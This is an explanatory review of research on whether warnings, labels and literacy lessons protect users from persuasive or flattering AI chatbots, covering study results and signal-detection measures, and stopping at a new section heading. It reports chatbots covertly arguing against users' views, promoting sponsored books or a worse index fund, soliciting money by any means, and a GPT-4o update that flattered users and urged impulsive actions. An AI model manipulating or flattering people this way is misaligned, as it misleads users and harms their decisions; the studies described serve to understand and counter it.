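# Can user literacy training counter persuasive or flattering AI outputs?

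## What user training is meant to protect against

User literacy training is any lesson, game, workshop or warning that aims to change how a person uses or judges the output of an AI system. It ranges from a one-line notice above a chat window to a course of about twenty hours. Schools, employers, lawmakers and AI companies often propose it as protection against chatbots that persuade or flatter people. The law already requires some of it. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which became applicable on August 2, 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*).

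Training changes some behavior in some settings, and so far it has worked better against persuasion than against flattery. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed Americans a one-paragraph warning that chatbots can be instructed to persuade, which cut the shift in their political opinions by about half. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a warning banner over a flattering chatbot. People who saw the banner trusted the chatbot a little less than people who didn't, but were about as sure that they were in the right. Warnings about persuasion can fail too. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of chatbots that argue people out of conspiracy beliefs, found that the chatbots were not detectably less effective when participants knew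 beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them.

### Persuasion, flattery and plain error

Persuasive AI is AI that someone has instructed or trained to move a person's beliefs, attitudes or choices in a given direction. For example, in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the catalog as sponsored and promoted those titles. Someone who asks such a chatbot for a good thriller gets a recommendation that a client has paid for, even though everything the chatbot says about the book may be true.

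This definition covers honest argument as well as trickery. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which gets around their reasoning by deceiving them. This distinction complicates training, because a person who learned to dismiss everything a chatbot argues would be safe from manipulation but would also miss the good reasons.

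Sycophancy, or flattery, is an AI system's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user whether or not this is warranted. For example, a woman might describe a quarrel with her sister, leaving out most of the sister's side, and the AI might tell her that she did nothing wrong. The opinion this answer supports is her own, and no client asked the AI to promote it.

Researchers disagree about where flattery begins. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviors in them by whether the output favors the user's position or the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. Forty-four papers covered models openly giving in to the user on a checkable fact. Only one covered models quietly lowering their standards to suit the user's supposed ability. In the paper's survey of 106 experts, 94.3%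 agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but the experts disagreed over which behaviors count, especially softened feedback and avoided criticism. Teaching people to recognize gushing praise therefore covers only the forms that are easy to spot.

Plain error is a separate problem from persuasion and flattery. A chatbot with the wrong closing time for a museum will give that time to anyone who asks. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define a sycophantic failure as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied, whereas a failure of competence occurs even when the user has signaled no belief. Looking things up works well for an error like the closing time. It helps less against a salesman's selection of true facts, and there is little to look up when a chatbot gives a verdict on a family quarrel.

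Persuasion and flattery can also occur in the same conversation and have different effects. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an experiment with 616 people, most of whom spoke aloud with a chatbot about feminism. Chatbots instructed to hold a position moved people's opinions toward it. Nearly all the conversations contained flattery, which affected how people experienced them but was not associated with how far their opinions moved. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because there were few conversations without flattery for comparison. Still, it fits the general picture that arguments change people's opinions, while flattery mostly makes the conversation pleasant without changing them.

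### How large the persuasive effects are

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from randomized trials, which assign people by chance to a treatment group or to a control group that gets nothing or a neutral substitute. Because assignment is random, a later difference between the groups reflects the treatment rather than who was in them. To compare trials that use different scales, researchers divide that difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. The result is the effect size, written *d* or *g*, and 0.2 usually counts as small.

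*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measure of how well AI can persuade people in an attentive conversation. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated the proposal again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, all at least semifinalists in major international competitions, who picked the topics, did paid research and competed for cash prizes. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations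 by about 7 pence per person, and the AI increased them by about 21 pence.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human reply length and typing speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Listeners were also poor at detecting false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up. Any training that relies on users to spot falsehoods therefore has to teach that skill almost from scratch.

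Two things shrink the threat. One is time. Among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues reached again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The other is that real users seldom sit down for a quarter of an hour of argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 people at random to one of three arrangements. Some used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, some used an unmodified chatbot, and some used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these figures correspond to 1 and 21 percentage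 points. (The 21 points are not comparable with Hackenburg's 12.9, which come from a 0-to-100 scale.)

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a debate. This seems right for politics, but it is less reassuring for purchases and investments, where people ask chatbots for advice and someone else may have a stake in what they choose. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund lowered the share of correct choices by almost 30 percentage points.

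### Why training on human approval produces flattery

A chatbot can learn to flatter without being told to. Developers typically use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in the final stage of training a language model. People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to build a reward model, a program that predicts how well people will like an answer, and then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. If the people comparing answers even slightly prefer those that agree with them, the reward model reflects that preference and the adjustment amplifies it.

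Shapira and colleagues worked out when training makes a model more flattering. In an idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward score and *β* is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If a model initially agrees with a user's false belief half the time and corrects it half the time, agreement scores one point higher than correction, and *β* is 1, the rate of agreement rises from 50% to 73%. If the model initially agrees only 1% of the time, the same training raises the rate to just under 3%. Flattery therefore grows most, in percentage points, when the model is already split between agreeing and correcting.

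It is less clear how strongly people prefer agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human comparisons. Preferred answers were more agreeable than their rivals more often than the reverse, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but ties were the most common result in all three. The preference for agreement was also often strongest where the user was right. Yet in Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes by real users, the margin reached 23.4 points on moral and interpersonal claims that an automated grader judged invalid. These results weaken the claim that people simply like flattery, but even a modest preference for agreement where the user is wrong is enough for Shapira's mechanism to work. The paper also found a source of flattery unrelated to approval ratings. Across 14 models, placing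 a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's feedback signals include the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give ChatGPT's answers.

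### What the training consists of

The mildest warning banner in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues said only that users were talking to an AI. A stronger one added that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the strongest mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

Orchinik and Rand wrote a one-paragraph warning telling readers that language models sometimes make honest mistakes, can also have motives beyond accuracy, and may present only one side of an issue. Psychologists call this forewarning, which means telling people before they see a message that it is meant to influence them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested a different warning. They told some of their 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT was biased against their own party, and this cut its persuasive effect by 28%. ChatGPT was correcting a misconception about economic policy, so the warning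 made accurate information less persuasive.

Training videos and games usually build on inoculation, also called prebunking. The psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1961 that, as with vaccines, people who meet a weakened form of a manipulation should later resist the real one better. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) describes 90-second videos that researchers ran as advertisements on YouTube, and *Bad News*, a game in which players produce misinformation themselves. Researchers made both to counter online misinformation, before anyone considered using them for chatbots.

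Workshops and courses add supervised practice. In Komissarov's online course, students sort tasks by risk and decide whether to accept each AI output, verify it or take it to a human expert. He argues that telling people about AI's failures cannot replace the experience of being fooled by AI. This is plausible, but his evidence from AI teaching is informal observation of his classes, with no control group. Orchinik and Rand also got a sizable effect just by telling people in a single paragraph, though they measured it right after the conversation.

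### From noticing to acting

Whatever its length, training has to get a user through several steps before it protects anyone. Take a customer whose bank's chatbot recommends an expensive fund:

1. She notices that the advice leans toward one product.
2. She attributes the lean to the chatbot and the bank behind it, and not to the merits of the fund.
3. She discounts the advice, or checks the fees somewhere else.
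4. She buys a different fund.
5. Several weeks later, with no warning on the screen, she does the same with the next recommendation.

Users can know that they are talking to an AI without noticing what it is trying to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. In one group, the chatbot carried a prominent "AI-generated" label, which 97.8% of the group remembered afterward. That group's opinions moved 13.1 points, compared with 12.6 points in the group without a label. The label added little, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. When the researchers also disclosed the chatbot's instructions to persuade, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

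With flattery, the failure came at a later step. The stronger banners in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues made users see the chatbot as less objective and less trustworthy, which covers roughly the first two steps and part of the third. They did not reliably change how users judged their own conduct or how willing they were to make up with the other person, which the researchers would have missed if they had asked only about trust.

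The same caution applies to any study that measures only knowledge or trust. Quizzing people on how language models work, or asking how far they trust chatbots, doesn't show whether they decide differently. In one of their two experiments, Orchinik and Rand also had participants choose where a $100 donation should go. But participants made that choice minutes after reading the warning. Testing whether any effect lasts would require a second measurement weeks later, when the warning is no longer on screen.

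## How to tell better judgment from general distrust

Someone who ignores all of a chatbot's answers will never be misled by them, but will also miss the correct ones, which are the majority on most everyday questions. So when people trust an AI less after a lesson, they may have learned to judge its answers better, or they may just distrust all of its answers more. To tell which, researchers have to record how people respond to correct answers as well as wrong ones.

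### Counting both kinds of mistake

Over-reliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. Let *O* be the share of wrong answers that a person accepts, *U* the share of right answers that she rejects, and *a* the AI's accuracy, meaning the share of its answers that are right. Her expected share of reliance errors is then

(1 − *a*)*O* + *aU*

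Suppose a student accepts half of an AI's wrong answers and rejects a fifth of its right ones. If the AI is right half the time, she makes 35 errors per 100 answers, 25 by accepting wrong answers and 10 by rejecting right ones. If the AI is right 90% of the time, she makes 23 errors, 18 of them by rejecting right answers. Her habits are the same in both cases, but with the more accurate AI most of her errors come from distrust.

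Some everyday AI tools are already in this range. Oumi, an AI startup, checked 4,326 of the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. It found 85% of them accurate in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. Google objected that the test questions contained errors and don't resemble real searches. At 91% accuracy, a lesson that lowers over-reliance by ten percentage points does more harm than good if it raises under-reliance by more than about one point.

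### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, can measure discernment separately from distrust. It assumes that each answer seems more or less sound to the user, and that she accepts those that seem sounder than some cutoff. Right answers seem sounder on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. Her sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in units of their spread. Her criterion, *c*, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between those averages. Training that improves discernment increases *d′*, while training that only teaches distrust raises the cutoff, so she rejects more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

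Researchers can calculate both numbers from the answers people accept. *H* is the share of right answers accepted (1 − *U*), and *F* is the share of wrong answers accepted (*O*). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A positive *c* means the person leans toward rejecting answers.

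The table applies these formulas to an invented user before and after two different lessons.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* | *c* | Errors per 100 if the AI is right 50% of the time | Errors per 100 if the AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 | 33 | 19 |
| After a lesson in distrust | 50% | 16% | 1 | +0.5 | 33 | 47 |
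| After a lesson in discernment | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

Both lessons cut over-reliance from 50% to 16%, so they would look equally effective in a trial that counted only accepted wrong answers. But the lesson in distrust more than doubles the user's errors with an accurate AI.

People can also start out too distrustful. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied signal detection to more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people who had an AI's advice on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer or spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. People switched to its answer in only 34% of cases when it correctly contradicted their first answer, and kept their own answer in 80% of cases when it contradicted them and was wrong. Given how often each situation arose, refusing good advice led to about 14 errors per 100 decisions, and taking bad advice led to about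 3.

How readily people should accept an AI's advice depends on who is more accurate. In one of the datasets, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They were right 51% of the time on their own, while the AI was right 87% of the time, so they could have improved by accepting more of its advice, without getting better at telling good advice from bad. The AI systems in these datasets mostly gave a label or a probability, whereas a chatbot gives a fluent argument for its answer, which may be harder to reject.

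### A four-minute text for Estonian students

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a short lesson about chatbots on 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school. Nineteen students, chosen at random, read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails (with screenshots of real mistakes) and how to use it wisely. The other 17 read only the text's general introduction. On average, students took 4.3 minutes to read the full text and 0.9 minutes to read the introduction.

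Everyone then got eight math puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's worked solution. Four of the solutions were wrong. In one puzzle, five women greet the people they know with a hug. Tiina hugs four times, so she must have hugged all the others, but ChatGPT's solution had one of them, Eerika, hugging nobody. For each puzzle, the students first decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer. If they declined, they chose from four other options.

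The group that read the full text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. It also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1% in the control group, a difference that was significant (*p* = 0.025) and fairly large (*d* = 0.78).

In the experiment, where half the answers were wrong, these rates come to 37.5 reliance errors per 100 answers without the text and 42.8 with it. If the AI were right 90% of the time, they would come to about 23 without the text and 38 with it. The text lowered over-reliance on wrong answers by 7.2 percentage points but raised under-reliance on right answers by 17.7. It would therefore reduce total errors only if the AI were right less than about 29% of the time, and few people would keep using a chatbot that was wrong so often.

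This calculation treats both mistakes as equally harmful, but often they aren't. Accepting a wrong drug dose is much worse than double-checking a right one. At 90% accuracy, though, the text would do more good than harm only if accepting a wrong answer were more than about 22 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, which is conceivable for drug doses but not for homework.

In signal detection terms, the group averages give a criterion of −0.51 without the text and −0.15 with it, so students who read it were less ready to accept answers. Sensitivity was 0.73 without the text and 0.37 with it. On these estimates, the text made students more suspicious and no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

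The estimates are very uncertain because they come from 36 people who each saw four puzzles of each kind. Judging by how widely the students' scores varied, the true change in over-reliance could plausibly be anything from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise, and the true rise in under-reliance could be anything from 2 to 33 points. If both were at their most favorable, the text would help with any AI that was right less than about 92% of the time. Puppart and Aru also dropped five students who had read the full text in under 30 seconds. Only the full-text group could lose students this way, so those who remained were probably more careful than the control group, which should have made the text look better, if anything.

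The calculation also assumes that students would treat a more accurate AI the same way, but they might become less careful after a run of good answers. Students can also avoid a reliance error and still give a wrong final answer. They rejected a wrong answer 69 times but found the right one only 22 of those times, which is hardly better than guessing among four options. Students who rejected a right answer always lost the point, because the researchers had removed ChatGPT's answer from the options. Outside the experiment, someone who rejects a right answer can still work it out for herself.

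In Puppart and Aru's study, students who took longer to decide about wrong answers accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41), and students who took longer over right answers rejected more of them (0.35). Puppart and Aru suggest from the first result that over-reliance comes partly from fast thinking, but distrust could explain both results as well as careful thought could.

### When a disclaimer did better

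Short messages don't always increase distrust at the expense of judgment. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 Americans difficult logic questions from the law school admission test. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was wrong half the time, and answered again. Some saw the plain advice. Others saw it with a one-sentence reminder to verify the information, with low-confidence words highlighted in red, or without the final answer, which they had to infer.

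Among people whose first answer differed from the AI's, those who saw the plain advice accepted 56% of the wrong answers and rejected 34% of the right ones. With the reminder, they accepted 44% and rejected 29%, so both kinds of mistake became less common. With the highlighting, they accepted 38% of the wrong answers but rejected 48% of the right ones. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the reminder would lower the combined number of mistakes from about 36 to 31 per 100, and the highlighting would raise it to 47. The highlighting would have looked better than the reminder if the researchers had measured only how often people accepted wrong answers.

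The evidence for the reminder is modest. It significantly changed the ratio between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers (*p* = 0.04), but the fall in under-reliance alone was not significant. The reminder also brought no clear improvement when the same people estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Bo and colleagues point out that people may stop noticing a disclaimer that never changes. Still, the result shows that a message can make people more careful with wrong answers without discouraging them from accepting right ones.

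### Which outcomes can show discernment

Researchers who test training on users choose among several outcomes, and most of these can't distinguish discernment from distrust.

| Outcome | What researchers record | Can it show discernment? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated literacy | How well people think they understand AI | No |
| Trust or intention | How far people trust an AI or expect to follow its advice | No |
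| Attitude change | How far an opinion moves after a conversation | Only if the trial includes both good and bad arguments |
| Agreement or switching | How often people follow the AI or change their answer to match it | Only if split by whether the AI was right |
| Final accuracy | How many final answers are right | Partly, because the result depends on how often the AI is right in the test |
| Decisions on right and wrong advice | *O* and *U*, reported separately | Yes |

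Self-ratings are the weakest of these measures. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies that compared how well people thought they understood AI with how they scored on a test, and found a correlation of 0.055, with a margin of error that included zero. The Estonian students who read the full text felt better informed than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, so a trial that used only the questionnaire could have seemed successful. In a larger trial of a two-hour lesson for French pupils, Clerc and colleagues (2026) also found that self-reported knowledge did not predict how well pupils solved problems with AI.

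Trust and intentions are closer to behavior but can still differ from it. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little trust in AI, citing made-up facts and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily. Researchers can record both. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, compares people's stated willingness to rely on an AI with how often they used its predictions. Even a perfect match between the two would not show whether people had judged the AI's advice well, because following advice is sensible when the advice is good.

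Records of behavior have the same problem when researchers don't separate right advice from wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. Eight measured how often people agreed with the AI, and eight measured how often people switched to its answer. Neither measure shows whether the AI's advice was right. Ten experiments used a stricter method that counts only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. This excludes cases where people accepted the AI's answer because they had already reached it themselves. Puppart and Aru could not exclude such cases because their students didn't give their own answers before seeing ChatGPT's.

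Persuasion trials usually measure attitude change, but a smaller change can mean that people resisted a bad argument or that they dismissed a good one. The one-paragraph warning that halved the shift in Americans' political opinions protected them only to the extent that the chatbot's arguments were bad. The warning that ChatGPT was biased against people's own party made a correct message less persuasive. In a better trial, the chatbot would make a well-supported case in some conversations and a misleading one in others, and researchers would check whether the warning mainly reduced the effect of the misleading one.

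Misinformation researchers faced this problem earlier. *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) recommends judging a lesson by how well people distinguish true content from false. Other researchers have since reanalyzed games that teach people to spot manipulation, using signal detection to separate this ability from a general tendency to doubt. The two can differ a lot in size. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, an analysis of studies with 194,438 participants in total, people rated true news as much more accurate than false news (*d* = 1.12) and had a smaller tendency to doubt news in general (*d* = 0.32).

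The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, warns that a study may also make people more skeptical simply by showing them more false items than true ones. The same could happen in AI trials where half the advice is wrong, since people who notice this have good reason to be more suspicious. Reporting *O* and *U* separately lets readers calculate error rates at a more realistic level of AI accuracy, but it can't remove suspicion that the test created.

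This is harder to apply to flattery, because *O* and *U* require a right answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that conversations about relationships or careers often have no agreed standard of correctness, and that a user may accept one part of a long reply and reject another. For family quarrels, researchers could use cases where independent judges largely agree on who was at fault. A good warning would make users who were at fault less sure they were right and leave the others as confident as before. Where judges disagree, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest following people for days or weeks to see whether they reached their goals and how they were doing. Such a follow-up would need a randomized comparison group, since things can turn out badly even after good advice.

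## Warning people that an AI may be trying to persuade them

Psychologists were testing warnings about persuasion decades before chatbots existed. In a typical experiment, a researcher tells some students that they are about to hear a speech in favor of something they oppose, such as tougher exams. All the students then hear the speech and give their opinions. If the warned students agree with it less than the others do, the warning made them more resistant. Researchers now use much the same design with chatbots.

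### How a warning might create resistance

In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model, in which people resist once they recognize that someone intends to persuade them. For example, a shopper who hears that a coat suits her gives the remark less weight if it comes from a clerk on commission than from a friend, because she takes the clerk's words as a sales technique. If the model is right, a warning should help most where people would otherwise miss the motive. It should help little with a television commercial, but more with a chatbot that people treat as a neutral reference work.

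But people who recognize a motive to persuade still need an answer to the argument. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo found that when people expect a message against their own view on a subject that matters to them, they start thinking of objections and reviewing the reasons for their view before it arrives. A warning can also prompt objections during the message by making people listen for weak points. This takes effort and some knowledge of the subject. Someone who knows nothing about zoning law can be wary of a chatbot's case for changing it and still be unable to think of an objection.

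People may also resist persuasion without thinking about the subject. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) describes a theory called reactance, in which people who feel that someone is trying to change their mind hold on to their view to protect their freedom to disagree. They would then resist good arguments as firmly as bad ones.

Wood and Quinn pooled the results of the older experiments in two meta-analyses. In the twenty experiments that measured opinions after the warning but before the message, the warning moved people *toward* the position they were about to hear (*d* = 0.37). Wood and Quinn think people shifted a little early to protect their self-image, so that they wouldn't have to see themselves as gullible later. The shift occurred on subjects that people cared little about, and in some experiments it disappeared when the researcher canceled the message.

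Another 23 experiments measured opinions after the message, and in those the warnings produced resistance. In a smaller meta-analysis of 12 experiments (Benoit, 1998), the average correlation between getting a warning and resisting the message was 0.18, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.37.

In all the experiments that Wood and Quinn included, people received the message within 15 minutes of the warning, so the experiments can't show how long a warning's effect lasts. Wood and Quinn also found no sign that the effect depended on the strength of the message's arguments. With so few experiments they could easily have missed a difference, but the result doesn't support the hope that a warning alone will teach people to tell good arguments from bad.

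### A paragraph before the conversation

Orchinik and Rand applied this idea to chatbots in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants rated their view on a political subject, talked with a chatbot for at least three exchanges, and rated their view again. The chatbot argued against their initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle of the scale. Before the conversation, some participants read the one-paragraph warning that language models can have motives beyond accuracy and "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate." The warning didn't tell them that the chatbot they were about to use had been prompted to do so.

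In one experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing and zoning with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. Persuasion was scored from 0 to 100 by averaging answers to five questions, including where to send a $100 donation. People who had read a warning that the AI might be trying to persuade them were 1.81 points less persuaded than those who had not (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 2.89).

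In the other experiment, 1,216 people talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 disputed questions, such as the death penalty or background checks for gun buyers. The same warning reduced the shift in opinion by 3.23 points, which just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). A third group read the warning plus a sentence naming the side that the AI was instructed to argue for. Their shift was 3.50 points smaller than the control group's (*p* = 0.046), close to the effect of the warning alone, so naming the side added no detectable benefit. Perhaps people could tell which side the chatbot was on as soon as it replied. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a modest added benefit.

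Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand calculate that warnings reduced persuasion by 48.1%, with a confidence interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. Measured in points, the pooled reduction was 2.06 (0.73 to 3.40). People who got no warning moved by an average of 8.42 points, so the reduction in points is only about a quarter of that movement, compared with nearly half in the percentage estimate.

The two figures can differ because they average the results in different ways. Suppose a warning halves persuasion on two subjects, from 4 points to 2 on housing and from 12 to 6 on immigration. If nine-tenths of the evidence is about housing, the pooled reduction is 2.4 points. But if the average movement counts both subjects equally, it is 8 points. The warning seems to remove 30% of the movement even though it removed half on each subject. Something like this probably happened here. The pooled reduction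 of 2.06 points is close to the result of the larger and more precise housing experiment, while the average movement of 8.42 points has a very wide confidence interval (0.50 to 16.34), a sign that movement differed a lot between the experiments.

Still, the evidence for "half" is weaker than its narrow confidence interval suggests. The housing result was 3.3 standard errors from zero and the results with Grok were about 2, yet the pooled percentage is 8.3 standard errors from zero. This may be because the percentages were calculated from small samples. In the second experiment, each of the 15 questions had only about 27 people per group. If the unwarned group moved a lot on a question by chance, the warning seems to produce a larger percentage reduction, and the calculation also tends to give that question more weight.

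Another problem probably makes the warning look less effective than it was. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, even if they haven't talked to a chatbot in between. Since the chatbot nearly always argued against people's first answer, some of the 8.42 points is probably this drift, which no warning could prevent. If so, the warning removed more than a quarter of the real persuasion. Overall, a reduction of between a quarter and a half seems plausible, which is a large effect for a one-paragraph warning.

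General trust in AI fell by 0.83 points more on a 100-point scale among people who saw a warning than among those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protects people against political persuasion without making them suspicious of AI as a whole. The result makes a large loss of trust unlikely. But people can report unchanged trust in AI and still dismiss a sound argument from a chatbot, and the experiments never had the chatbot correct a mistake.

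The experiments also leave out much of ordinary use. Nobody knows whether the warning would still work a week later, or once people had seen it at the top of fifty conversations. And because the chatbot mostly argued against what people already thought, the experiments provide little evidence about a chatbot that pushes people further in the direction they were leaning, which they could resist only by arguing against their own side.

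### Playing the part of a model in training

A longer lesson could help people recognize persuasion without a notice. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a tutorial called LLMimic, in which people spend about 15 minutes playing a language model in training. They predict the next word in a text, imitate sample answers, and choose between two acceptable answers to earn a higher reward. Some exercises are about persuasion. For example, they produce persuasive messages about losing weight and see how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details.

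The experiment had 274 American participants. About half used LLMimic, and the rest watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then dealt with a chatbot in one of three situations:

- **Charity:** The chatbot asked for a donation to Save the Children.
- **Solicitation:** The chatbot tried to get money out of the person by any means, for no particular cause. OpenAI originally devised this task to test whether its models could manipulate.
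- **Hotel:** The chatbot helped the person book a room in New York and gave priority to certain "featured" hotels.

Fan and colleagues counted the chatbot as successful if the person agreed to pay or picked the target hotel. Across the three situations, LLMimic multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 0.58 (*p* = 0.045). In the solicitation task, 32.4% of the control group agreed to pay, and an odds ratio of 0.58 would bring that down to about 22%. The confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.99, which corresponds to between 14% and 32% paying in that task. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect, and the result could have been non-significant if a few participants had decided differently.

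Participants knew the money was imaginary, although the researchers asked them to behave as if it were real. People may be more generous, or less careful, with imaginary money.

It's also unclear why the tutorial worked, if it did. LLMimic raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy from 51.4 to 55.2 on a scale that goes up to 70, but neither those ratings nor trust in AI predicted who resisted the chatbot. Trust also fell by similar amounts in both groups. Unlike the video, the tutorial was interactive and covered persuasion, so the experiment can't show whether playing the role of a model in training adds anything to hearing about persuasion.

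Success rates were lower after LLMimic in all three situations, including the request for charity. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like general resistance, but also see some signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, the LLMimic group gave more than the control group to charity ($72 versus $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 versus $61). This comparison is fragile because only about 11 people in the control group agreed to pay the chatbot with no cause. It also leaves out everyone who refused, although the tutorial was mainly meant to affect whether people refuse.

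### Labels on AI-written text

Legislators have shown more interest in a simpler notice, a label saying that AI wrote a text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a short message by GPT-4o in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

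The messages raised support by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. Support rose about as much among readers who saw the AI label as among those who saw no label (a difference of 0.11 points, confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people found the message or whether they would share it. Readers had noticed the label, since 94.6% of those told that an AI wrote the message believed the label.

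The label's wording may have helped the AI persuade people, because "Expert AI model" recommends the AI as well as disclosing it. A plain "AI-generated" label might have reduced persuasion a little more. The margin of error is also consistent with the label reducing persuasion by up to 1.7 points, not far below the 2.1-point reduction from Orchinik and Rand's warning. However, Gallegos and colleagues chose little-known policies so that opinions would move easily, which gave the label a good chance to show an effect.

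Other experiments have found that labeling text as AI-written has negative effects, but mostly on how people rate the text. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. In another, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought its author less competent, but were just as willing to use the advice and pass it on. Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a political message don't reliably predict how much it will change their views.

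### Attacking the AI's reliability in advance

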